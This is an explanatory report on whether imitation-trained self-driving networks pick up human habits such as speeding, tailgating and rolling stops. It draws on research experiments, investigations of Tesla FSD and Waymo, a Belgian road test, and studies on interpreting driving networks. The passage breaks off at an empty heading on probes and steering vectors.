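A network with a memory can also go wrong by simply repeating the driver's previous action, without inferring anything about style. This matches most of a recording because people at the wheel mostly continue what they were doing a moment ago. Wen and colleagues give the example of a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. The recorded actions are a long run of "brake" followed by a long run of "throttle", so a policy that repeats the previous action is wrong only at the step where the light changes. It would match 99 steps of a 100-step recording, but if it had to drive, it would never leave the junction.

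Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem, and measured it on six simulated robots, none of them a car. They gave each network the last two observations, then trained a small separate model to predict the network's next action from its previous nine. A network that copies its own past actions should be easier to predict in this way than the expert, and the networks were easier to predict for all six robots. For a two-legged walker, the prediction error was 0.0247 for the expert and 0.0046 for the network. Networks that were more predictable also tended to perform worse. The walker fell over because its right knee stayed extended, and another robot never started moving under some of the networks.

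Copying the previous action is one case of causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's action without causing it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera view that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can achieve a low training error by braking when the light is on. But on the road it won't brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after braking has begun.

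De Haan and colleagues support this with results from Wang and others, who trained two versions of a driving network in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, one with the car's recent path as an input and one without. The version with the history predicted recorded actions better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better). But it covered 46% less distance and needed 2.94 interventions on average against 1.30. It also had 6.49 collisions against 3.38, though collision counts varied so much that this difference alone is weak evidence. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern, low error on recordings but poor performance once the policy acts, as the general symptom of causal confusion.

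A copycat network that has begun to accelerate hard would tend to continue after the reason has passed, which resembles Roidl's finding that angry people drove faster for two kilometres. But it would prolong gentle braking just as readily, so copying explains only why a mood-like episode might last. Something else would have to start the episode and make it aggressive.

### Experiments on the transfer of style

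Li and colleagues tested whether a network can pick up distinct ways of driving from a mixed, unlabelled set of human demonstrations in TORCS, a car-racing simulator. In one task, people passed another car on the left or right, and in another, they took a bend in the inside or outside lane. Each task had 80 demonstrations of 100 frames.

The method builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. One drives in the simulator while the other learns to tell its driving from the human recordings, and the driving network scores better the harder it is to tell apart. Li and colleagues added a code with two possible values to the driving network's input and trained a third network to recover the code from the driving. The driving network scored better when the third network recovered the code correctly, so the scoring favored two distinguishable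 ways of driving that both looked human.

After training, one code value made the car pass on the left and the other made it pass on the right. The recovered code also sorted the human recordings into left and right passes with 81.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 90.8% for a network trained with the correct labels. Without the code, GAIL blended the two manoeuvres, and the car passed on the right and then swung sharply to the left.

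That blended manoeuvre would look reckless, although both groups of demonstrators had passed normally. Zhang (2019), in *End-to-end Learning for Autonomous Driving*, a doctoral thesis at New York University, describes a worse case. If half the drivers steer left around a slow car and half steer right, the average minimises squared error, and the average is to steer straight into the car.

To avoid this, Zhang trained a network that assigned probabilities to three options in each situation and chose among them. The demonstrations came from a program that followed the lane in TORCS and changed lanes at random. The three options came to correspond to keeping the lane, moving left and moving right, although nobody had labelled them. The average squared steering error was 0.0021, compared with 0.0124 for a network with a single output. Setting the option by hand also controlled what the car did,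 so an engineer could switch between the behaviours the network had learned.

Both experiments support the mixture formula. A network can learn separate modes of behaviour from unlabelled recordings, and one input can select among them. But left and right are about the easiest modes to separate, because they differ in every frame of the manoeuvre. Calm and aggressive drivers overlap far more. The designers also fixed the number of modes in advance, at two and three, whereas drivers' tempers don't fall naturally into a set number of types.

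In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024), Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues at the University of Tübingen changed the demonstrator's driving style but kept the task the same. The demonstrator was a rule-based program in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. By default, it slowed down early for pedestrians, even while a parked car still hid them. The researchers adjusted it to brake later and more sharply, so that it stopped about 4 metres from a pedestrian in plain view. The program itself hit pedestrians as often as before, but networks trained on the adjusted demonstrations hit about a quarter as many pedestrians as networks trained on the originals.

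Changing the demonstrator's driving style therefore had a large effect on the networks that copied it, even though the demonstrator was equally safe either way. Surprisingly, the more abrupt demonstrator produced the safer networks. Zimmerlin and colleagues think this is because the abrupt version braked for something visible to the network. The early braking depended on simulator data about hidden pedestrians, so there was little in the camera image for the network to connect it with.

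If that explanation is right, which human habits transfer should depend partly on whether the training data shows what triggers them. When a driver tailgates a slow car in the outside lane, the trigger is visible in every recording. When a driver speeds because of a quarrel at breakfast, the network can't link the speeding to its cause, so the speeding only adds to the general spread of speeds. A cut-in is an intermediate case, because the camera records it but a short training clip may leave it out.

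None of these experiments varied how aggressive the human demonstrators were, and none tested for an anger-like state by comparing drives with and without a provocation. Other studies may have done so, since many papers on driving networks appeared in 2025 and 2026. So far, though, the case that networks inherit aggression or anger-like states from human drivers rests on the mathematics of imitation and on experiments about other habits.

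### Caution and recklessness that nobody demonstrated

Copying can also make a network more timid than its demonstrators. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) examined networks that output a series of future positions for the car. The demonstrator, again a program in CARLA, aimed for only four speeds (29, 18, 7 and 0 km/h), but the network's speeds covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h.

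The network slowed down when it was uncertain because it averaged over possible futures. A green light ahead may stay green or turn red, so in similar-looking recordings the demonstrator sometimes continued at 29 km/h and sometimes stopped. If the demonstrator continued in 80% of them, an averaging network would approach at about 23 km/h. In one case that Jaeger and colleagues show, a cyclist cut in front of the car, and the car stopped in time because the network's uncertainty had already slowed it down.

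They then compared ways of choosing the speed, similar to those in the table above. Networks that output positions, and so averaged, hit other vehicles 0.70 times per kilometre. A version that gave each speed a probability and drove at the most likely one had 1.25 collisions per kilometre, which fell to 0.83 when it drove at the probability-weighted average instead. Averaging thus made the cars safer around other traffic, but it does almost nothing for safety at the stop sign. This is because a substantial share of the demonstrations at a green light pull the average speed down, while only one driver in 200 does so at the stop sign.

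Cloned cars may also fail to move when they should, which Codevilla and colleagues call the inertia problem. In recordings, a stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so a network can learn to connect low speed with not accelerating. This can happen even if the drivers it learned from were in a hurry. In their CARLA tests, Codevilla and colleagues counted the drives that failed because the car made no attempt to move for at least the last eight seconds. The share of such failures grew with more training data.

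A cloned network may drive in ways that look reckless without having copied a reckless habit. It learns from situations that its demonstrators got into. Once it drives, a small mistake takes it somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where it makes a larger one. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) reports this in policies trained on 45 minutes of recorded traffic from a Los Angeles highway. The cloned policies predicted the next moments about as well as policies trained with GAIL. Over longer stretches, the cloned ones drifted away from the human paths, collided more and spent more time off the road. The simulator may have caused some of the collisions, because the other cars followed their recorded paths and could not fully react.

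The drivers on that highway stayed on the road, so the cloned policies didn't learn to run off it from them. A network that drifts too close to the car in front and brakes late might have the same problem rather than a habit copied from tailgaters. Giving the cloned policies a memory, so that they could use a longer history, brought little or no improvement.

A network that rolls through stop signs didn't necessarily copy drivers who do. Zimmerlin and colleagues trained networks to choose among eight target speeds, using a standard technique that gave less weight to speeds that were common in the data. Zero was the most common, mainly because cars wait at red lights, so the technique also gave less weight to brief stops for signs and pedestrians. The program the networks copied had stopped properly throughout, but the researchers believe that ignoring those brief stops became an easy shortcut.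 When they removed the technique, the overall driving score rose from 82 to 85 out of 100.

Chance in the training process can have similar effects. Codevilla and colleagues trained two networks on the same ten hours of driving with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. One network pressed the throttle harder and was more likely to rear-end other cars. The other crashed less but often ran out of time because it kept stopping when there was no hazard. Across twelve such training runs, the success rate on tasks with other traffic could change by up to 42%. All the networks learned from a program that followed the traffic rules and avoided collisions, so neither the aggressive network nor the overcautious one got its driving style from a human.

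## Do cars on the road show habits inherited from human drivers?

A car that speeds through a village may have learned to speed from human drivers. It may also be following a rule an engineer wrote, a setting its owner chose or a speed limit it misread, and a bystander could not tell which.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) offers the most public evidence for separating these causes, because regulators, journalists and campaigners have examined it. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval rules lets a manufacturer ask for exemptions for new technology. Tesla's web page of evidence for European regulators, also titled *Article 39*, describes a neural network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans". It is less clear which other human habits the system learned.

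### Stop signs

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because the test version of FSD could roll through all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). According to the recall notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the car would do this only if it approached below that speed, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, and the system detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla used a software update to switch off the function, which it had introduced in October 2020.

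A list of conditions like this comes from engineers. Hand-written code still did much of FSD's planning at the time, and Tesla told owners in the menu description of its "Assertive" profile that the car might perform rolling stops. People roll through empty junctions, and Tesla's engineers evidently chose to copy the habit, which they could also choose to delete.

Rolling stops came up again at the August 2023 demonstration of version 12, where Tesla said that only about 0.5% of drivers stop fully at stop signs. This time there was no rule to delete, and Tesla said the network had needed special training to stop fully.

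The 2023 remark is probably the clearest public sign that a commercial driving network picks up an illegal habit from ordinary drivers. Tesla published no data with it, so nobody outside the company can check how Tesla counted a stop, or whether the network rolled through stop signs before the special training. Tesla has since tested FSD on fixed routes in European cities, where safety drivers intervened at 191 of 2,707 stop signs, but the published results do not separate rolling stops from other errors.

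Human habits may also have reached the network through the people who label its training data. Business Insider reported in 2024 that Tesla had told some annotators to ignore certain road signs, such as those forbidding a turn on red or a U-turn. A former worker said the aim was for the car to drive like a person rather than a robot that only follows rules. If annotators leave out a sign, the car learns what to do there mainly from the recorded drivers, some of whom will have ignored the sign. The account comes from workers who spoke to one outlet, and it does not establish how much the instruction changed the cars' driving.

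### Speeding in the labellers' clips

In May 2026, Reuters published an investigation based partly on interviews with nine former Tesla data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. According to Telegraph India's version, labellers watch video from cars using FSD, mark good and bad driving, and pass problems on to engineers. The former employees described cars that failed to pull over for emergency vehicles or left motorcyclists too little space. The Next Web's *The people who trained Tesla's self-driving AI won't ride in it* (2026) reports that at least five of the nine labellers routinely saw clips of FSD exceeding the speed limit, and that engineers and managers treated this as a low priority.

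Reuters did not see the videos, and Tesla did not answer its detailed questions. Labellers see only the clips that Tesla assigns to them, so they could report that speeding was familiar but not how often it happened per mile. A clip of a speeding Tesla also doesn't show whether the speed came from the network or from the owner's request.

The low priority may matter more than the clips themselves. If Tesla's engineers focused on rarer and more dramatic failures, a common human habit could have persisted across versions without anyone deciding to keep it. The labellers' accounts fit this explanation, but they fit a programmed speed margin equally well.

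### Speeding as a setting

American owners can choose how fast FSD drives. TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla's supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the driving modes Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max, and says that the system can exceed the posted limit in the United States. Tesla introduced Mad Max in October 2025. The mode drives faster and changes lanes more often than Hurry, and NHTSA soon said that it was in contact with Tesla about it. When a Tesla in Mad Max mode weaves past slower traffic, the obvious cause is that someone selected that mode.

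Tesla has not published enough about the profiles to show where their driving styles come from. Engineers might have written each profile as a set of limits on speed and lane changes. Or they might have trained the network on drivers with different styles and used the menu to select among them, much as the added code did in Li and colleagues' racing simulator. In that case, the owner would be choosing how much of a human habit the car reproduces.

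Instead of the five modes, European cars have had a "speed offset", which lets the car exceed the limit by a percentage the driver chooses, and a "contextual max speed", which adjusts to the traffic. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum percentage by which FSD can exceed a limit in Europe from 50% to 10%. In a 50 km/h zone, this reduced the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. Tesla could cap the speed by changing a number, regardless of what the network had learned about speed.

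The cap works only if the car identifies the speed limit correctly. A car that mistakes a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h zone could drive at 55 km/h without exceeding its 10% margin. In a road test in Belgium, FSD often made this error.

### The Belgian test

Testers from johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety, drove a Tesla with FSD for about 400 km over three days in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla's supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). They focused on 30 km/h zones, residential streets where pedestrians have priority and the limit is 20 km/h, and cycle streets, where Belgian law forbids cars from overtaking cyclists.

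johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that in the Brussels region the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the tested stretches of 30 km/h zone. On those stretches, its average speed was 44 km/h. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* adds that with no car ahead and no red light, the share rose to 59% and the average to about 46 km/h. The testers used the standard mode and had switched the speed offset off, so a sporty setting cannot explain the result.

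Misreading the speed limit can explain much of the speeding. The car displayed the wrong limit on about 90% of the tested stretches. Often it recognised the 30 km/h sign and displayed it correctly, then changed to 50 km/h a few seconds later without passing another sign, and adjusted its speed to match. The car sped on 55% of stretches, so it must have been both speeding and displaying the wrong limit on at least 45% (90 + 55 − 100), which is about four-fifths of the stretches where it sped.

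The average speed fits this explanation too. The Tesla averaged 44 km/h, which is well over a limit of 30 but under the limit of 50 that it had displayed. An ordinary speeder who believed the limit was 50 might drive at 55.

The signs were legible. Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* relays a comparison in which a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign reader got all seven limits right and the Tesla got one. So the fault probably lies in what Tesla's software does after it reads a sign. A zone limit applies until another sign ends it. If the software dropped that limit after the next junction and went back to the ordinary urban limit, that would explain the observed switch from 30 to 50. This is conjecture, and so is the possibility that Tesla trained the part that estimates limits on how fast people drive, in which case the car could have learned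 wrong limits from their speeding.

Evidence from Australia also points to misreading. In a 100-day road test published by the University of Queensland (2026), drivers had to intervene more than 90% of the time at speed limits that apply only at certain hours, such as those in school zones. In one case, FSD slowed down for a school zone in the evening, outside school hours. Trouble reading the hours on a sign would produce that error, unlike a copied habit of speeding.

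The car's behaviour around cyclists is harder to classify. It did not recognise the correct limit on any of the cycle streets and repeatedly tried to overtake. On one drive it tried to pass the same cyclist four times, and the supervising driver stopped each attempt. Overtaking a bicycle is common and legal on most roads, so a network that had learned to overtake but had not learned the rules for cycle streets would try again whenever it detected a large enough gap. This would have looked impatient to the cyclist, but to show that the car had learned impatience, the testers would have needed evidence that the later attempts were riskier than the first, for example because the car accepted smaller gaps.

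The rest of the test is evidence against general aggression. The car was usually cautious and polite around pedestrians and cyclists, yielding early and giving them space, and it slowed for a cat. A driver who sped out of impatience would be unlikely to yield so readily. Speeding and yielding together are easier to explain if the car was driving like a polite person who thought the limit was 50.

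The test was small. The 42% rate of speeding on residential streets, for example, came from five streets out of twelve, so one more or fewer would have changed it by eight percentage points. The testers also belong to a group that campaigns on the subject. After receiving the report, the RDW told Reuters that conclusions about vehicle systems need a thorough evaluation of all the relevant information, according to Emirates 24/7's *Tesla FSD misreads speed limits, exceeds 30 km/h zones and overtakes cyclists*.

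### Gentler than Tesla's customers

FSD appears to drive much more smoothly than human Tesla drivers, according to Tesla's own figures. For its European application, the company counted how often cars in North America accelerated, braked or cornered at 3 m/s² or more between June and September 2025. It compared more than 500 million miles under FSD with more than 8 billion miles driven by people in Teslas with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

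| Events per 1,000 miles, North America | Highway, FSD | Highway, person driving | Other roads, FSD | Other roads, person driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up at 3 m/s² or more | 1.1 | 19.5 | 41.3 | 240.5 |
| Braking at 3 m/s² or more | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 16.3 |
| Cornering at 3 m/s² or more | 11.3 | 26.0 | 364.6 | 816.1 |

Away from highways, people accelerated hard about once every four miles, and FSD did so about once every 24 miles. The two rates should have been close if the network had copied Tesla's customers closely, so the gap is evidence that FSD does not reproduce its owners' habit of accelerating hard.

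The car could have become smoother than its human examples for several reasons. Tesla may have kept abrupt drivers out of the training data, and it has its own trained drivers record examples in Europe. Averaging over many demonstrations would also soften extremes, as it did for the tailgaters in the earlier arithmetic. Or Tesla may limit acceleration after the network proposes a path. We can't tell from the table which of these was responsible.

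Tesla admits several weaknesses in the comparison. It could not adjust for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it warns that people may choose to use FSD in different conditions from those in which they drive themselves. It calls the figures "observational associations", not the results of an experiment. The mix of roads within the "other roads" category also differed. In 2025, minor local roads made up about 12% of off-highway mileage with FSD and about 21% with people driving. This could explain some of the sixfold gap, but hardly all of it.

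If a person takes over from FSD and then brakes hard or accelerates out of trouble, the event may count as human driving, even though FSD made it necessary. Tesla tries to limit this problem in its European figures by using engineering drivers who are told to intervene as little as possible. Their cars also accelerated hard far less often than customers did, but they covered only about 250,000 miles in this comparison, and the drivers knew they were testing the system.

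Smooth driving does not rule out tailgating. Tesla cites research that links hard acceleration with tailgating and frustration, but the five measures in this part of its evidence (emergency braking, hard acceleration and braking, cornering, horn use and indicator use) include neither following distance nor speed. The horn figures are not evidence about the network, because FSD cannot sound the horn.

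The emergency-braking figures come closest to a test of tailgating. In North America, automatic emergency braking, which intervenes when a crash is imminent, activated 31 times per million highway miles under FSD and 119 times with people driving. If FSD habitually followed too closely, it would probably trigger more of these activations when the car ahead braked suddenly. The low rate is evidence against frequent dangerous tailgating, but weaker evidence against moderate tailgating, because a computer that reacts quickly can follow closely and still brake in time.

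None of these figures bears on emotional tendencies, because totals over months of driving would hide a brief change after a cut-in.

### Speeding because everyone else does

In its fifth exemption request, Tesla also asked the European authorities to let FSD drive at a speed that suits the surrounding traffic, even when this is above the speed limit the car has detected. The function, which Tesla calls "vision max speed", uses camera images to raise the car's maximum speed.

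As evidence for this request, Tesla compared its car's speed with that of surrounding vehicles going the same way at 708 randomly selected moments from test drives in Europe. It excluded moments below 25 km/h, leaving 680. In 98% of these, the Tesla drove at or below the median speed of the traffic. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

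Tesla included a moment only if its car was already above the detected limit, so the analysis cannot show how often FSD speeds. It shows only that when FSD exceeds the detected limit near other vehicles, it is rarely the fastest. This is partly because a moment could qualify with just one other vehicle nearby, and a car following that vehicle in the same lane cannot drive faster than it for long.

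The phrase "detected limit" is also ambiguous, because the limit FSD detects may not be the true one. If FSD reads a limit of 50 on a road where the true limit is 90 and everyone is doing 85, speeding up to 85 corrects an error and breaks no law. But if it correctly reads a limit of 90 and everyone is doing 105, matching them is speeding. Tesla presents the function as a correction for wrongly detected limits, but both cases would have entered the sample, and the published figures do not separate them.

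In the second case, the car would be copying the speeding drivers around it rather than repeating a habit learned in training, and it would stop speeding when they slowed down. A network could do both, which makes the source hard to identify in busy traffic. On an empty road the car has no other drivers to copy, so speeding there could point to a learned habit. In Belgium, however, the wrong speed limit is a simpler explanation for the faster driving with no car ahead.

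In *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation in Brussels, called on the European Commission and the member states to reject both speed functions. Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity* explains that UN Regulation 171, which governs such driver-assistance systems, bars them from letting the driver set a default margin above the speed limit. ETSC argues that the speed offset directly breaks this rule and that Tesla's exemption did not cover it.

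On contextual max speed, ETSC accepts that a car may use road layout and markings to work out the limit, but it considers the speed of other vehicles a bad guide because they may be speeding. Europa Press' *Grupo de seguridad de la UE pide retrasar la votación* (2026) reports the objection that the function lets other drivers' offences justify the car's own. ETSC also notes that the Belgian testers used neither function, so the speeding in Brussels had some other cause.

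Tesla's argument has some merit. A car that keeps to 50 when everyone around it is doing 65 encourages tailgating and overtaking, and it could go even slower if it misreads the limit. But if many cars match the speed of the traffic, they become part of the traffic that other cars match. Speed limits would then have less effect on the average speed, even if no car drove faster than those around it.

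European governments disagree about how much this matters. TimesLIVE reported in June 2026 that the Swedish Transport Administration had recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. Denmark and Estonia approved the system on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the EU rejects the system, the provisional Dutch approval of April 2026 will lapse after six months, along with the national approvals based on it. The EU had still not decided at the start of December 2026. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), the member states might vote on 15 December on the system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving.

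### Red lights

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas with FSD. The agency cited 58 reports of traffic violations, which involved 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had driven through red lights, and others had turned into oncoming lanes. This was one of four active NHTSA investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance systems in May 2026, according to the Reuters article in Telegraph India.

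People run red lights too, so the cars may have copied this from them. But people who do it on purpose mostly speed up on yellow and cross just after the light changes, as the angry students did in Abdu and colleagues' simulator experiment. Some complaints in NHTSA's opening document instead describe a car that stopped at a red light and then set off before it turned green. Others describe a car that displayed the wrong colour for the light. These complaints are consistent with the car misperceiving the signal, for example by reading the one for a neighbouring lane.

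The locations also suggest confusion over signals rather than a learned habit. NHTSA noted that several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. A habit learned from millions of drivers should appear at many junctions, whereas a confusing arrangement of signals would cause repeated failures in one place. A car that sets off after a long wait could still have learned something like impatience, which investigators could check by comparing how long the cars waited before moving. Turning into an oncoming lane is even less likely to be a human habit, since very few drivers do it intentionally.

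### Assertiveness by design at Waymo

Waymo's driverless taxis had a reputation for excessive caution. The Wall Street Journal reported in late 2025 that they had begun to drive more like impatient city drivers, changing lanes more quickly and hesitating less. A Waymo product manager told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive cars disrupted the traffic around them.

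Waymo says it deliberately made its cars more assertive. It may have used human driving data to do so, but the report does not establish how the software changed. The case shows that a company can choose to make its cars drive more like pushy humans, so a change in behaviour over time is weak evidence that cars inherited habits from human drivers unless the developer also discloses what it changed.

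### What retained speeding would cost

Speeding is equally dangerous whether a car copied it from human drivers or misread a sign. In 2020, Alexandra Mueller and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, estimated how much of the safety benefit of automation depends on avoiding such behaviour. For *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, they examined more than 5,000 police-reported crashes from a US survey and sorted them by the drivers' errors.

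The researchers then imagined that every vehicle drove itself, noticed every hazard and could not become incapacitated, but otherwise made the same choices as people. This removed the 24% of crashes that came only from errors of perception and the 10% that involved a driver who was drunk, ill or asleep, leaving about two-thirds of the crashes. Many of these involved what the researchers call planning and deciding errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions, driving aggressively or following too closely. Such errors played a part in about 40% of all the crashes in the sample.

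The estimate is probably too pessimistic about a car that speeds but never gets distracted. Such a car would brake sooner than a person and avoid some of the crashes that the researchers assumed would still happen. The crashes also date from 2005 to 2007, before automatic emergency braking became common. The 40% covers several kinds of error that often occur together, so obeying the speed limit would not by itself prevent that share of crashes. Still, the study shows that good perception alone would leave a large share of crashes.

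The speeds from Brussels give a more concrete idea of the cost. Suppose that a child steps out 14 metres ahead, and that the car starts to brake one second later at 7 m/s². From 30 km/h, it covers 8.3 metres before braking and 5.0 metres while braking, and stops just short of the child. From 44 km/h, it covers 12.2 metres before the brakes come on. Its speed on reaching the child is then

√(12.2² − 2 × 7 × 1.8) = 11.1 m/s

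or about 40 km/h. A computer could react in less than a second, and the speed on impact would then be lower. At half a second it would be about 22 km/h, while the car that had kept to 30 km/h would have stopped with almost five metres to spare.

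## What can be found by looking inside the network?

The testers in Brussels could see their Tesla speeding and read the limit on its display, but they could not check how the software had arrived at 44 km/h. A developer can record every number that a network computes between the camera image and the planned path. Each number is the activity of one unit. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activity changes with every image, so a developer can compare it between calm and aggressive driving. The activity is unlabeled, so researchers have had to work out what it represents and which parts of it affect the driving.

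### Why no weight is labelled "aggression"

Training does not assign each habit its own place in the network. Suppose a network adds up contributions from 384 units to choose its following distance, and copying aggressive drivers has shortened its headway from 1.8 to 0.9 seconds. A single unit could account for the whole difference. But if all the units share it equally, each contributes only about 0.002 seconds, and an engineer who switched them off one at a time would notice no change.

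Units also tend to have several meanings. A network can represent more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units, an arrangement known as superposition. Two units are enough for three features if the features point in directions 120 degrees apart:

car ahead = (1, 0); red light = (−0.5, 0.87); merging car = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit has the value 1 for a car ahead and −0.5 for either a light or a merging car, so a later layer can use it to detect a car ahead. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If a car merges while another is ahead, the unit drops to 0.5 and the reading becomes uncertain. An engineer who inspected only that unit would find that it responds to all three features, and could not say what it is for.

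Real driving networks show similar overlap. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) examined GTRS, a network that scores many candidate paths separately on criteria such as progress, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights, then picks the best path overall. The study found several features that respond to a car in front, depending on its distance, type and colour. Together these features influenced all the scores, including the one for traffic lights, probably because a car close in front often means a junction is near. Removing such a feature to cure tailgating might therefore also change how the car behaves at red lights.

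Aggression may also be only a slight shift in many decisions, like the extra 5 km/h in the pooled studies. An engineer would then have to average the network's activity over many scenes to find it.

### Highlighting parts of the image

In 2017, Bojarski and colleagues applied a highlighting method to PilotNet that uses maps of how strongly each filter responds at each place in the image. The method averages the maps in each layer, enlarges the top layer's average to the size of the layer below, and multiplies it by that layer's average. It repeats this down to the original image, so a region stays bright only if it was active in every layer.

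To check the result, the engineers shifted only the highlighted regions of 200 images sideways. This changed the steering almost as much as shifting the whole image did, while shifting only the background changed it far less. The highlighted regions included lane markings, the lower edges of cars and, on a road without markings, parked cars along the side.

This is good evidence about which objects affect the steering, but the same method would not reveal tailgating. A network that follows at 0.7 seconds and one that follows at 1.8 seconds both depend on the car ahead, so the method would highlight that car in both. The networks differ in what their later layers do with the distance. An anger-like state would be even harder to detect this way, because the event that triggered it may no longer be in the image.

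Motzkus and Bernhard add that highlighting can mislead when a feature responds to the weather, the layout of the whole scene or the car's own speed, which isn't in the image. Removing an input gives a clearer answer. When they removed the rear camera from a driving network called iPad, its internal features did not change, so a driver pushing from behind cannot trigger any of iPad's habits through that camera.

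### Written explanations

Some recent driving networks, called vision-language-action models, take in camera images and output both a path and sentences about it, such as "slowing for the pedestrian". *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these models, points out that some designs compute the text and the path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text. If such a model wrote that it was closing the gap because the last car had cut in, the explanation may sound plausible even though the decision had other causes.

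*CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested whether driving models' reasoning affects the paths they plan. For the same scene, it replaced the reasoning with texts prescribing emergency braking, a turn or aggressive acceleration. The models planned nearly identical paths each time, as long as they had either the images or a record of the car's recent motion. The paper concludes that current driving models produce their reasoning alongside the path rather than as a step towards it.

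A model that ignores false text may still use its own reasoning. If the camera shows an empty road, it is sensible to ignore a sentence that calls for emergency braking. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) includes a check that avoids this problem by removing from the image an object that the model's reasoning had singled out. The model then writes new reasoning and plans a new path, and the check measures how both change. If the reasoning had named the true cause of the original path, removing the object should change the path.

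A model may also contain the right information without acting on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) distinguishes a network that has no internal representation of a hazard from one whose representation doesn't affect the car's path. These failures look the same from outside. The same distinction applies to provocation, since a network could retain information about being cut off without driving any differently.

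Explanations that a model learns to write from training examples may also fail to reveal inherited habits. If those examples describe careful driving, a model could learn to write "keeping a safe distance" while following the vehicle ahead by only 0.7 seconds. Few examples are likely to say that the driver was annoyed. If the text does not affect the path, deleting every impatient sentence from the training data would not remove the impatient driving.

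### Forcing decisions through named concepts

Researchers at MIT and the self-driving company Motional tried to make the explanation part of the decision. They published their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), in *Nature*, in 2026, with Eoin Kenny as first author. CW-Net translates a planner's internal activity into concepts with names such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist". Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's account of the research, writes that the final decision-making stage acts only on these concepts. In simplified form:

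internal activity → concept scores → path

If the last stage receives only the scores, the path can't change unless a score changes. In that case, the concepts on the dashboard help cause the car's behaviour, whereas a sentence generated alongside the path may not.

The team installed CW-Net in a real car with an early, experimental planner and drove it on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety operator behind the wheel. In one case the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle that did not exist, which Tomov attributes to its training data. A bystander could easily have concluded that the car was habitually timid around cones.

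In another test, the car correctly stopped for a cyclist, but the display showed that the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and the safety driver became more cautious. Later analysis confirmed that a backup safety system had braked the car. A backup could hide a network's aggression in the same way. If the network planned to follow 0.7 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and a separate system kept the gap at 1.5 seconds, anyone measuring the gap would find nothing wrong until an engineer changed the backup.

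CW-Net performed almost as well as leading driving algorithms, with a difference in driving capability of less than 1%, according to Tomov. MIT AeroAstro, the university's aerospace department, says that larger online studies using situations recorded in Las Vegas gave similar results to the road tests, and that the explanations made participants significantly better at predicting what the car would do.

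The concepts in these examples describe traffic situations, not the driver's temper. Suppose there is no concept for impatience and each score carries only the information in its name. Then a past cut-in that leaves all the scores unchanged cannot affect the path, so CW-Net would filter out the emotional reaction to it. Constant aggression could remain, because the final stage still determines how hard the car brakes for a given score. For example, a car could correctly display "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" but brake too late every time.

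The scores may also carry information that their names don't describe. If a score can take any value from 0 to 1, the network might learn to output 0.80 for a cyclist after a calm stretch and 0.84 for the same cyclist after a provocation, and its final stage could learn to respond to the difference. The dashboard would show "Close to Cyclist" both times. Engineers could check for this by rounding the scores and measuring whether the driving changes.

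Adding a concept called "impatient" would require labelled examples, and recordings rarely show whether a driver was impatient or merely late. Concepts for the circumstances, such as "cut off in the last ten seconds" or "waiting for over a minute", would be easier to add, and researchers could then measure how much each one shortens the gap the car accepts. The planner's memory would have to cover those periods.

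### Probes and steering vectors

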